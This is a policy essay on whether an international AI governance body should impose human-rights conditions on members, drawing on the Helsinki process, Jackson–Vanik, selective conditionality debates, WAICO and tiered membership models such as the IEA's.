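The Final Act is a poor precedent for making human rights a condition of entry, because it had no entry test. The participants adopted the principles "irrespective of their political, economic or social systems", and nobody examined their human rights records first. Leonid Brezhnev signed for the Soviet Union, Erich Honecker for East Germany and Nicolae Ceaușescu for Romania. Spain signed under Franco, less than four months before he died. Principle I recognises each state's right to choose its own political system. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China similarly claims equal rights for all countries regardless of social system.

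Western governments set conditions on the conference's agenda but did not require the Soviet Union to hold free elections. Soviet officials had been proposing a European security treaty since 1954, at first with the United States only as an observer. According to the State Department, NATO members wanted the United States and Canada to take part fully, a peaceful settlement over Berlin, and talks on reducing forces in Central Europe. They also insisted that the conference discuss human rights and contacts between people.

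### From a promise to an inspection

Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept the borders and communist governments that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe. They got a promise in Principle III that all frontiers were inviolable, but Principle I allows frontiers to change peacefully by agreement. West Germany needed that clause to keep reunification possible.

In return, the Soviet Union conceded Principle VII and the humanitarian basket. Many people in the West thought these concessions were worthless. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said the Soviets could write the humanitarian provisions "in Swahili" for all the difference they would make (Pap, 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, a review of recent historical work).

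The Final Act also required every government to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible. The main Soviet newspapers printed it in full, so Soviet citizens could read what Brezhnev had signed and hold him to it.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov, the human rights activist Elena Bonner and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected complaints from prisoners, religious believers and people refused permission to emigrate, and sent reports to the governments that had signed the Final Act. This was close to Rotblat's idea of societal verification, except that citizens reported on rights rather than weapons. In January 1977 about 240 Czechoslovaks, including the playwright Václav Havel, issued Charter 77, which asked their government to keep its promises. It cited both the Final Act and the two UN human rights covenants, which Czechoslovakia had ratified and which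 were legally binding.

Both governments responded with arrests. The Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* contains KGB memoranda from November 1976 and January 1977 on stopping the Soviet groups. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The philosopher Jan Patočka, a spokesman for Charter 77, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still active and free, and they closed it.

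Foreign governments could still raise these cases at the Final Act's review meetings. Pap summarises research by Andrei Zagorski, who found that Western diplomats had mostly raised individual cases in confidence until President Jimmy Carter's administration began naming victims publicly at the Belgrade meeting of 1977–78. The activists never had direct access to the meetings. The Belgrade meeting ended with a short statement that didn't mention human rights, but the governments agreed to meet again in Madrid.

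At Madrid, the Soviet Union wanted a conference on European disarmament. Western delegations held out for further meetings on human rights, and in 1983 the participants agreed to both. The disarmament conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and took nearly three years to reach an agreement, which went well beyond the military measures in the 1975 Final Act.

| Measure | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
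|---|---|---|
| Notice of large exercises | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size requiring notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Compulsory for exercises above 17,000 troops |
| On-site inspection | None | Yes, with no right of refusal |

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) allows a state that doubts another's compliance to request an inspection of a specific area, giving its reasons. The host must reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request, even if it disputes the reasons. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect the area by land or air, and their government sends a report to every participating state.

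No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, of up to two days each, so foreign inspectors could spend at most six days a year checking the Soviet Union. They could survey an exercise but had no right to enter sensitive installations or military vehicles. An AI treaty could use a similar compromise and let inspectors count chips without reading the models stored on them.

The Soviet concession still mattered despite these limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

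According to Pap, the historian Oliver Bange argues that Mikhail Gorbachev's government made concessions on human rights to get what it wanted in these military negotiations. East Germany's secret police regarded this as a "sell-out". Orlov's case was also part of US–Soviet talks that autumn, and he met President Ronald Reagan at the White House on 7 October 1986, as the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) records.

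The next review meeting opened in Vienna a month later, and the Soviet delegation proposed holding a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments would attend only if the Soviet Union released prisoners, allowed freer emigration and stopped jamming foreign radio stations. By January 1989 it had done enough for them to accept.

### Did the promises help to end communist rule?

Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the human rights norms agreed at Helsinki contributed directly to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. He says the Final Act changed the agenda of East–West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, emphasises the international network of activists who made human rights central to diplomacy between the blocs.

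The repression of the monitors is a problem for this thesis. Douglas Selvage, whose research Pap also summarises, found that by 1982 the security services had crushed organised dissent in most of the Soviet bloc. But the services couldn't stop the network's Western members from lobbying, and the bloc's governments needed Western economic help and arms control agreements. Selvage calls the result "transformation by linkage".

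Other scholars think economic decline mattered more. The price of oil, the Soviet Union's main source of foreign currency, fell by about half in 1986. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that Soviet leaders retreated from the Cold War largely because they could no longer afford it. The historian Archie Brown gives more weight to Gorbachev's convictions, since another leader might have put up with decline for years. Blanton, in *The End of the Cold War*, warns against "retrospective determinism", which makes the outcome look inevitable because we know how it ended.

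Comparisons between countries give the sceptics some support. Poland's Solidarity movement, the largest opposition in the bloc, grew out of strikes over meat prices in 1980, and the strikers' first demand cited a labour convention rather than the Final Act. Albania signed the Final Act only in September 1991, after student protests had forced its communist rulers to allow opposition parties in December 1990. On 4 June 1989, Solidarity won a partly free election in Poland, and the government accepted the result. On the same day, the Chinese army was killing protesters around Tiananmen Square, and China's leaders kept power.

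Thomas could answer that Albania changed only after its neighbours had, and that Helsinki shaped what Gorbachev thought a European government owed its citizens. The evidence is consistent with the Final Act having played a supporting role. It probably made repression riskier for governments that needed Western help, and showed Gorbachev which reforms would earn Western trust. It would have done much less to restrain leaders who were prepared to shoot and could withstand the consequences.

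### The two Copenhagen texts

In June 1990, after most of Eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen, the CSCE states met in Copenhagen. They promised free elections by secret ballot and a clear separation between the state and political parties, and they invited observers from other participating states to their elections.

The 1990 Copenhagen Document is a non-binding promise among states that already took part in the CSCE, including the Soviet Union. It is separate from the EU's Copenhagen criteria, which date from 1993 and set the conditions for joining the EU. At a meeting in Moscow in October 1991, the participating states also addressed the old conflict between Principles VI and VII by agreeing that human rights commitments are a legitimate concern of all of them and not exclusively an internal affair. Governments accepted these stronger terms after one-party rule had collapsed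 or was collapsing, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a secure one-party state would do the same.

### Arms talks without rights, and trade with them

American negotiators took a different approach in the strategic arms talks of the same years, where they mostly left human rights out. The SALT agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers and missile defences, and neither government had to change how it treated its citizens. Carter criticised the treatment of Soviet dissidents in public, but the SALT II treaty that he and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 had no human rights clause.

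Leaving rights out made it easier to reach agreements that limited the most dangerous weapons, but those agreements did nothing for people like Orlov. Excluding rights also didn't protect SALT II from other disputes. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one. Both governments still largely kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

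Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik took the opposite approach and made trade depend on emigration. In August 1972 the Soviet government had imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to leave, most of them Jews. Under the Jackson–Vanik amendment, a communist country that restricted emigration could not get normal US tariff rates or government credits unless the president granted a waiver. Korey, who took part in the campaign for the amendment, describes it in detail in *Jackson-Vanik*.

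The threat worked quickly. According to the Jewish newspaper The Forward, Brezhnev was worried about trade, and the Politburo discussed the tax on 20 March 1973, within days of Jackson formally introducing the amendment. That week 44 educated Jews left without paying, and a journalist close to the KGB wrote that the government would no longer enforce the tax.

The wider bargain failed. In talks with Kissinger, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko proposed 45,000 Jewish emigrants a year, while the senators suggested 75,000. Jackson announced a "benchmark" of 60,000 in October 1974. Eight days later Gromyko wrote privately to Kissinger that the published letters distorted the Soviet position. Kissinger kept Gromyko's letter from the Senate, which approved the waiver arrangement by 88 votes to 0. That December Congress also capped US credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years.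 Moscow had wanted more than $1 billion over three years, which was more than four times as much per year. It cancelled the trade agreement in January 1975.

Korey blames the cap for the collapse, and the timing of the public Soviet rejection supports him. But Gromyko had objected before Congress settled on the cap, so the publicity probably mattered too. Soviet leaders could sign a public text that applied equally to 35 states, but a public quota imposed on them by a foreign legislature was much harder to accept.

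| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,800 | Diploma tax dropped |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Trade bargain fails in December |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Amendment in force |
| 1979 | 51,000 | SALT II signed |
| 1986 | Under 1,000 | Gorbachev's second year in power |
| 1989 | 72,000 | Vienna meeting ends |
| 1990 | 213,000 | US grants a waiver in December |

The figures up to 1975 come from a paper held by the Reagan Library, and most of the later ones from Korey. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1988) argued that Jackson had pushed too hard and that Soviet Jews had suffered as a result. Emigration fell sharply after the bargain failed, but Korey reports that it had already dropped by 40 per cent in the first half of 1974. Richard Perle, who helped draft the amendment, defended it on other grounds, saying it had shown millions of Soviet citizens that people in the West would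 stand with them (quoted in the Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations*).

The amendment can't by itself explain the later increases either, because it was in force during both the low years and the high ones. In 1979 Moscow wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, and ten years later Gorbachev was opening the country for his own reasons. The amendment's clearest success was the end of the diploma tax, which came while Moscow still hoped to keep the amendment from becoming law.

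### Would linkage work with China?

Linkage works only if the other government wants something it can't easily get elsewhere. In 1975 the Soviet Union wanted the West to accept its borders, and only the West could grant that. China wants advanced chips, but many of the Americans who care most about human rights in China also oppose selling it chips. China also wants recognition as an equal, which would be easy to offer, but WAICO and the UN already provide some of it. China may also want information about dangerous AI accidents. Withholding that information to get concessions on rights would be reckless, because an accident in China could harm Americans too.

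The side offering a reward also has to deliver it. Congress damaged its own bargain in 1974 by cutting the credits. China has direct experience of American linkage. The Jackson–Vanik amendment applied to it until Congress authorised an exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). In May 1993 President Bill Clinton made the next renewal of China's normal tariffs depend on progress in human rights. A year later he acknowledged that China had not made enough progress, but he renewed them anyway and dropped the link. American companies wanted the trade, and Chinese officials had guessed correctly that he would give way. China would have reason to doubt a similar threat about AI.

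People inside the country must also be able to hold the government to its promise. China's Charter 08, inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77, called for elections and independent courts. More than 300 people signed it in December 2008. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main drafters, to eleven years in prison, and he died in custody in 2017. Chinese engineers who tried to monitor a promise about AI surveillance would face similar risks, and the state could watch them much more closely than the Soviet Union could watch Orlov. Researchers abroad could study leaked files and public tenders, but they could not easily replace a monitoring group in Beijing.

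A review process could at least keep the subject on the agenda, and it would apply to democracies too. Pap cites Carl Bon Tempo's research on how the American civil rights group NAACP used the government's human rights commitments abroad to demand action on racial discrimination at home. If the United States signed a promise about AI surveillance, American campaigners could cite it to oppose government purchases of personal data.

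China's leaders have also studied the Soviet collapse. According to leaked excerpts from a December 2012 speech, Xi Jinping said the Soviet party fell because its members had lost their convictions and nobody was man enough to resist. A leaked party directive from 2013 warned officials against "universal values" and independent civil society. Such leaders are unlikely to repeat Brezhnev's mistake of treating a human rights promise as harmless. Albania's communist leaders stayed out of Helsinki partly because they believed stability at home required isolation, as Mëhill Kaba found in research that Pap summarises.

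China might still accept some texts that mention rights. Xi blames the Soviet Union's collapse on a party that would not defend itself, and he may believe that his own party could sign a vague promise and control the consequences. China has already endorsed one such promise, UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance. It would probably resist the parts of the Helsinki process that made the promise effective, such as domestic monitors and meetings where foreign governments name prisoners. If an AI safety agreement had to wait until China accepted them, it would probably produce neither inspections nor better treatment of dissidents.

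## The objection that Western conditions are selective

Governments with nothing to fear from a free election can also resent human rights conditions. Brazil and South Africa are democracies, yet both signed WAICO's founding agreement. Developing-country governments and scholars who object to Western conditions make three separate claims:

1. Western governments apply the standards selectively, holding some states to them and excusing others in the same position.
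2. The states that have to meet the standards had no part in writing them.
3. The conditions withhold technology that poorer states need.

Each of these claims could be true without the others, though people often confuse them. For example, a government can unfairly enforce a rule that everyone helped to write, while a group of rich states can be fair in how it enforces rules on states it never consulted.

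### The objection in governments' own words

In April 1993, shortly before a UN conference on human rights in Vienna, about 40 Asian governments adopted the Bangkok Declaration. It stresses "the need to avoid the application of double standards" and opposes making human rights a condition of development aid. At Vienna, Western governments also endorsed "universality, objectivity and non-selectivity". So no government officially defends selectivity, and the dispute is over how selective Western conditions are.

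India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, complained in March 2021 about how selectively political standards are applied and who writes them, after Freedom House and V-Dem had lowered India's ratings. He accused "self-appointed custodians of the world" of hypocrisy and said that they "invent their rules, their parameters".

African leaders were asking who set the rules long before anyone proposed an international AI body. In January 1980 Julius Nyerere, then president of Tanzania, asked when the IMF had become "an International Ministry of Finance". He was objecting to economic conditions, but the question of who sets the rules applies to political conditions too. The Malawian economist Thandika Mkandawire later wrote of "choiceless democracies", countries that held elections after foreign lenders had settled their economic policy.

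Brazilian officials mostly ask for a place in the negotiations. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva wants governments to run AI governance together, with a seat for every state, and says AI must not become a privilege of a few countries, according to Agência Brasil's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026). In a September 2025 statement published by Brazil's foreign ministry, the Ministério das Relações Exteriores, the diplomat Norberto Moretti asked the UN for "a defining role for developing countries" and warned against "new forms of structural dependency". The foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, used democracy as an argument for including more states. He told the 2025 Paris summit that AI could seriously harm democratic systems if a few actors controlled it unchecked, O Mundo Diplomático reported.

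A body with political criteria could still give Brazil what it asks for if Brazil helped to write them, but China rejects such criteria whoever writes them. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". In June 2026 the economic official Zhao Haibing criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development", according to Quartz. A month later Xi Jinping spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice in AI", according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

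### Do Western governments enforce conditions equally?

In *Rewarding Human Rights?* (2013), the political scientist Richard Nielsen studied aid to developing countries between 1981 and 2004. He found that donors tended to punish repressive governments with which they had few political ties. They were also more likely to cut aid when the repression harmed them or attracted wide publicity. Repressive allies were therefore less likely to lose aid, especially if their abuses stayed out of the news.

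James Lebovic and Erik Voeten reported in 2009 that the World Bank and other multilateral lenders cut their loans to governments that the UN Commission on Human Rights had condemned, while donor governments' own aid did not fall overall. An international body might therefore enforce a standard more consistently than its members do separately, although the Commission's members chose whom to condemn partly for political reasons.

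In August 2020 the EU withdrew part of Cambodia's duty-free access to its market because the government had suppressed the opposition. In the same month the EU's free-trade agreement with Vietnam came into force, although Vietnam allows no opposition parties. The EU can answer that Cambodia's access was a one-sided concession, legally conditional on respecting human rights treaties, whereas Vietnam opened its own market in return. But critics expect the EU to excuse precisely those governments that can offer something in return.

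Egypt is a similar case. In July 2013 the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. US law requires Washington to stop most aid after a military coup against an elected leader, so the Obama administration declined to say whether a coup had taken place. It held back some military aid and released it in 2015. The African Union suspended Egypt two days after the takeover.

Brazil has a more recent grievance. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law for punishing human rights abusers. Moraes was the judge overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup, and American officials accused him of censorship and arbitrary detention. The United States lifted the sanctions in December, after Brazil's Supreme Court had convicted Bolsonaro.

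The claim that Western conditions are selective is well supported. Aid, trade and sanctions differ from membership, but Davis's research on admission to international organisations also supports the claim.

### Who wrote the standards?

The best-known figures on who writes international AI agreements come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body. The report examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, and declarations by GPAI, the G7 and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven states took part in all seven, and 118 states, mostly developing countries, took part in none. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) cites the report and observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important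 efforts.

The figure of seven is of limited value, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and no more than seven states could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 states that took part in none is more informative, since they make up 61 per cent of the UN's 193 members. But the sample leaves out UN texts, such as UNESCO's Recommendation, and regional ones, such as the African Union's AI strategy, so the 118 have taken part in AI governance elsewhere.

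The count helps to explain who went to Shanghai. About 20 of WAICO's first 29 signatories had taken part in none of the seven initiatives, and South Africa had taken part only through the G20. The fullest list of signatories is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the car and technology site Supercar Blondie. Its regional totals match those in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

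The seven initiatives don't bind the 118 states, because a state has no duties under an agreement it never joined. But if an AI body made one of these texts an entry condition, states that had no say in the text would have to meet it or stay out.

The objection is weaker when a condition rests on the UN's human rights treaties. Most of Africa was under colonial rule when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN by 1966, when the General Assembly adopted the two human rights covenants without a dissenting vote. The historian Steven Jensen argues in *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016) that Jamaica, Ghana, Liberia and the Philippines did much to shape human rights law in the 1960s. More than 170 states, including Brazil and South Africa, have since joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. An AI body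 could cite that covenant to an African applicant with more authority than it could cite GPAI's "shared democratic values" or Amodei's list of safeguards, which he wrote for the United States.

### Who gets the technology?

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration used democracy as its test for access to American AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies and partners buy the chips freely while capping sales to about 120 other countries. The capped group included India, Brazil and South Africa, as well as Poland and Portugal, which are members of both the EU and NATO. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, and that month announced plans to supply chips for a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

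Access to American models has also become uncertain. Quartz reported that in June 2026 G7 leaders debated a plan to let only trusted allies use them. In the CEIAS collection, the researcher Veronika Blablová suggests that rapid changes in American policy might make China look like the more predictable partner. She thinks WAICO attracts members mainly because it might give them AI capabilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that "technological blockades" make countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

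But many researchers in poorer countries lack computing power because they can't afford it. The Brazilian sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira told Agência Brasil that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects at his university, he would have to spend 5 million on cloud storage from companies such as Amazon or Huawei. Changing an AI body's membership rules wouldn't reduce that bill, and buying from Huawei would still leave Brazil dependent on a foreign company. In Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026), Sorabh Bajaj of India's FLAME University similarly warns WAICO's members about "algorithmic lock-in", though he says the body offers capabilities "without Western regulatory demands".

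Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, thinks pursuing independence is a mistake. In an article quoted by Agência Brasil, he argues that countries would gain more from using the infrastructure big technology companies have already built than from copying last year's innovations. He may be right about the cost, but the companies he has in mind are American, and his government has shown that it can restrict access to them.

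How much technology an entry condition withholds depends on what the body gives its members. A coalition that shared chips among its members, as Amodei proposes, would deny those chips to states it refused to admit. A safety body that only collected reports and sent inspectors would have little technology to withhold.

### Why Brazil and South Africa joined and India stayed out

Brazil's government expects WAICO to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, to support training and to encourage open-source projects, according to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO voltada à cooperação* (2026). Brazil still has to ratify the agreement.

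Officials also want to protect against losing access to foreign technology. In April 2026, Brazil agreed to develop language models with the Chinese company iFlytek. The acting science minister, Luis Fernandes, said at the time that countries without their own AI capacity would depend on outside technology, and that their access to it might be limited (Brasil 247's *Governo firma acordo com China para desenvolver inteligência artificial nacional*). The United States had put iFlytek on a trade blacklist in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. A limit on surveillance would have raised questions about the partnership, but Brazil's officials apparently didn't consider those questions decisive.

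Brazil has joined WAICO without rejecting rules based on rights. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) calls its membership a hedge, because the government is also advancing an AI bill that closely follows the EU's approach. Brazil also belonged to GPAI, and its government says the country must not depend on either Chinese or Western models.

South African officials have said less about their reasons. Blade Nzimande, the science minister, promised to help make WAICO operational and thanked China for supporting South Africa's G20 presidency, according to allAfrica's *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (2026). The United States had boycotted the G20 summit South Africa hosted in November 2025, and President Trump then said he wouldn't invite the country to the next one. Nzimande later said the partnership with China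 was rooted in "solidarity, development cooperation and multilateral engagement" (Global Times' *South African minister calls for deeper sci-tech cooperation with China* (2026)). He also visited Huawei during the July trip, and his department's release, DSTI's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026), emphasises digital skills and infrastructure.

India shares many of these complaints but did not sign. Its government appears to have given no detailed public explanation. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as reasons, and Outlook Business points to India's tensions with China. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, and India belongs to Pax Silica.

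Indian officials want a say in global rules. A junior foreign minister was due to lead the country's delegation to the UN dialogue in Geneva, ten days before the Shanghai signing, according to IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In October Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, said that the United States and China shouldn't settle safety regulation without India and other countries (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026).

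The three democracies hold similar views about who should write the rules but differ much more in their relations with China. A government's signature on WAICO's agreement is therefore weak evidence of what it thinks about human rights conditions.

### Political conditions that Southern governments wrote

Developing countries also set political conditions for one another.

| Organisation | Main text | What it punishes | Suspensions include |
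|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Constitutive Act, 2000 | Taking power by unconstitutional means | Egypt (2013), Sudan (2021), Niger (2023) |
| Mercosur, a South American trade bloc | Ushuaia Protocol, 1998 | A breakdown of the democratic order | Paraguay (2012), Venezuela (2017) |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | Amended charter; Inter-American Democratic Charter, 2001 | Overthrowing an elected government | Honduras (2009) |

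The OAS is only partly Southern, since the United States and Canada are members. The other two texts are harder for a critic of political criteria to dismiss as Western. WAICO's first 29 signatories include Venezuela and Myanmar, whose military ruler the Southeast Asian group ASEAN began excluding from its summits in 2021. Sudan signed later, on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's notice. WAICO accepted all three countries after their neighbours had excluded their governments.

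These rules are narrower than a test of democracy. The African Union punishes governments for seizing power but does much less about those that never give it up. Eritrea remains a member in good standing even though it has not held a national election since it became independent in 1993.

Southern governments can apply conditions selectively too. When Chad's president died in 2021, a military council led by his son took over, and the African Union did not suspend the country. An African Union charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore civilian rule. Gabon's coup leader stood anyway in April 2025 and won, and the union lifted Gabon's suspension that month. In 2012 Mercosur's other members suspended Paraguay after its Congress removed the president in a hasty trial. They then used Paraguay's absence to admit Venezuela, whose entry Paraguay's senate had been blocking.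 The OAS excluded Cuba's communist government in 1962 but kept the dictatorships that ruled Paraguay, Nicaragua and Haiti.

Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010) found a similar pattern in how regional organisations respond to rigged elections. The organisations were less likely to act against geopolitically important countries, and more likely to act when election observers had documented the fraud. Governments in general seem to enforce conditions selectively. That doesn't excuse Western governments, but it means that handing enforcement to Southern ones wouldn't solve the problem.

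### Whom do the governments speak for?

A government that rejects outside conditions on grounds of sovereignty claims to speak for its whole country. Sputnik reported that Tanzania, another later signatory, signed WAICO's agreement on 31 July 2026. In an election nine months earlier, the authorities had kept the main challengers off the ballot and credited President Samia Suluhu Hassan with about 98 per cent of the vote. The signature is therefore not evidence that Tanzanians agree with their president about AI, though they may well do so.

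Surveys are a better guide. Afrobarometer, an African research network, interviewed people in 39 countries between 2021 and 2023. About 66 per cent preferred democracy to any other form of government, and 78 per cent rejected one-party rule. In an earlier round in 34 countries, 33 per cent chose the United States as the best model for their country's development, and 22 per cent chose China.

Those answers make it hard to argue that democracy is a foreign value that Africans don't want. But they don't show that Africans want foreign governments to enforce it, because someone can value elections and still resent being tested by outsiders. Support for democracy is also conditional, since 53 per cent of people surveyed in the same 39 countries would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Afrobarometer also can't work freely in the most closed states, where rulers and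 citizens may disagree most.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that China's version of sovereignty in practice means deferring to state control of information. If he is right, a rule that protects governments from outside criticism could leave their citizens with less protection. Brazil, by contrast, mostly uses the word to mean not depending on foreign companies.

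### Does unequal enforcement discredit the standard?

If the police stop only poor drivers for speeding, those drivers can fairly object to how the limit is enforced, but that isn't an objection to the limit itself. The police could treat everyone equally by stopping rich drivers too or by stopping nobody, and the unfairness alone doesn't settle which they should do. Someone who thinks the limit saves lives will want rich drivers stopped too. Similarly, a political prisoner in a country allied with Washington would presumably want Western conditions applied to that country as well.

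Critics can reply that powerful states will never enforce the rule against their friends, so the choice is between selective enforcement and none. Selective enforcement may still protect some people, but it also rewards governments for changing sides instead of changing their conduct, and it makes the standard look like a weapon against rivals. These harms are a strong reason not to let an AI body's members judge applicants by a secret or unexplained vote, but they don't show that the standard is wrong.

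The claim about technology is partly true, but most of the evidence concerns chip controls and cost, which would remain even if an AI body had no entry condition. The claim about authorship is the strongest. Most developing countries had no part in writing the main AI texts, and Western governments could not change that by enforcing every condition perfectly. The only remedy is to let developing countries take part in drafting. The resulting body might still have political criteria, since African governments might well ask for a rule against coups.

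## Placing the rights condition somewhere other than entry

The African Union's rule against coups doesn't prevent any African state from joining, because it applies only to members. An international AI body could also admit every state and apply its rights condition after entry, in at least five places.

| Place for the condition | Who decides | What a state loses by failing | How it breaks down |
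|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier of membership | Full members | Its vote | It may escape the duties too |
| Access to benefits | Suppliers, or a vote of members | Chips, models or money | Suppliers make exceptions for friends |
| Separate rights treaty | Each state, for itself | Almost nothing | The worst offenders stay out, or sign and ignore it |
| Limits on the body's own work | The drafters, then the staff | Help with particular products | The state buys the products elsewhere |
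| Suspension for defined conduct | A vote of members | Its vote or seat, for a time | Members protect allies, or the state leaves |

### A lower tier: the International Energy Agency

Seventeen industrialised countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, after Arab producers had cut off oil to countries they saw as supporting Israel. It is separate from the nuclear IAEA. Its members hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and release them together in a crisis. They must also belong to the OECD, according to the IEA's *Membership* page. This rule allowed Spain to become a founder under Franco but kept out India, a democracy that was not in the OECD.

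This rule became a problem as energy use grew outside the member countries. The Indian Express' *India seeks to join IEA* reports that members' share of world energy demand had fallen from over 60 per cent at the start to about 40 per cent by 2015. That year the IEA created an association status for non-OECD countries, which lets them take part in policy discussions but not in decisions. China was among the first to become an associate, and India followed in 2017. Members and associates together now account for about 80 per cent of demand.

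India applied for full membership in the International Energy Agency (IEA) in October 2023, mainly because it wanted a part in the agency's decisions. The members agreed to talks in February 2024. S&P Global's *EU supports IEA's closer ties with India 'within existing legal framework'* (2024) reported that Nobuo Tanaka, a former head of the agency, thought the members could either amend the treaty or unanimously grant India a "quasi-full membership" under the existing one. An EU official backed closer ties only within the existing legal framework, which suggests that the EU didn't want an amendment.

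Two years later the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said India's membership was "in its final stages", according to Hindustan Times' *India’s full membership in final stages*. The official summary of the same meeting only welcomed "recent developments in India's membership discussions" (IEA (2026)). In September 2026 the IEA still listed India and China as association countries. It named five states seeking full membership. China was not among them, but Brazil was, because the members had opened its accession in February (IEA (2026)). Brazil is also negotiating to join the OECD, so it may be able to satisfy the old rule without an amendment.

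Countries can benefit from associate status even without a vote. Nigeria became an IEA associate in July 2026, and the agency promised it policy advice, training and help with energy data, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria, IEA sign deal to strengthen energy data for policy, investment* (2026).

The drawback for the members became clear in March 2026, when war with Iran disrupted oil supplies and they agreed to release a record 400 million barrels. An Indian government source said beforehand that India had no plans to take part. Two days later the government said it stood ready to support the market, but it didn't say how (Tuoi Tre News' *India ready to support oil markets as IEA agrees record release* (2026)). India can choose to help, as it did in 2021 when it released 5 million barrels alongside the United States (Business Today, 2026), but only full members have a duty to join a release.

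An AI body that copied this arrangement would deny China a vote because of its human rights record, and might also exempt it from inspections. To prevent that, the treaty would have to apply the safety duties to every tier, and China would then ask why it should accept the same duties as states with more rights in the body.

### Observers and weighted votes

The ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes did not include China. Shortly before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of participation. Core members would be countries with an established safety institute, and only they would vote. Associates would join working groups and see some shared material. Observers, which could include companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects.

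Adan and colleagues suggested two ways to include China. The government could be an associate, which would allow cooperation on safety without committing the core members to work with China on subjects such as human rights. If that went too far, individual Chinese institutions could be observers. The institutions they named were a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT, a think tank inside China's industry ministry that tests AI models. Working groups with a fixed end date would provide a trial, since a failed collaboration would end with the project.

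The core members would decide all this, and an excluded institution would lose little except access to some meetings. The arrangement suits the exchange of testing methods but not inspections, because a university can't open another organisation's data centre or promise that a Chinese company will delay a release. CAICT is closer to the government, but that makes it harder to present as a purely technical guest.

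*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a plan from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, would go further and seek China's participation in a body based on the G20. The forum would write non-binding standards for national regulators to adopt. Any state home to a company above a set level of computing power would also be a full member, and the plan gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. SCSP wanted China inside partly because it feared that China would otherwise gather other countries around rival rules, a fear that seems reasonable given WAICO.

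The forum's entry rules don't include rights, but its agenda does, covering discrimination by AI systems and the use of AI for surveillance across borders. Regulators would review one another's work, and SCSP expects investors to avoid countries that do badly in these reviews. It cites Pakistan, where foreign investment suffered after the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, put the country on its "grey list".

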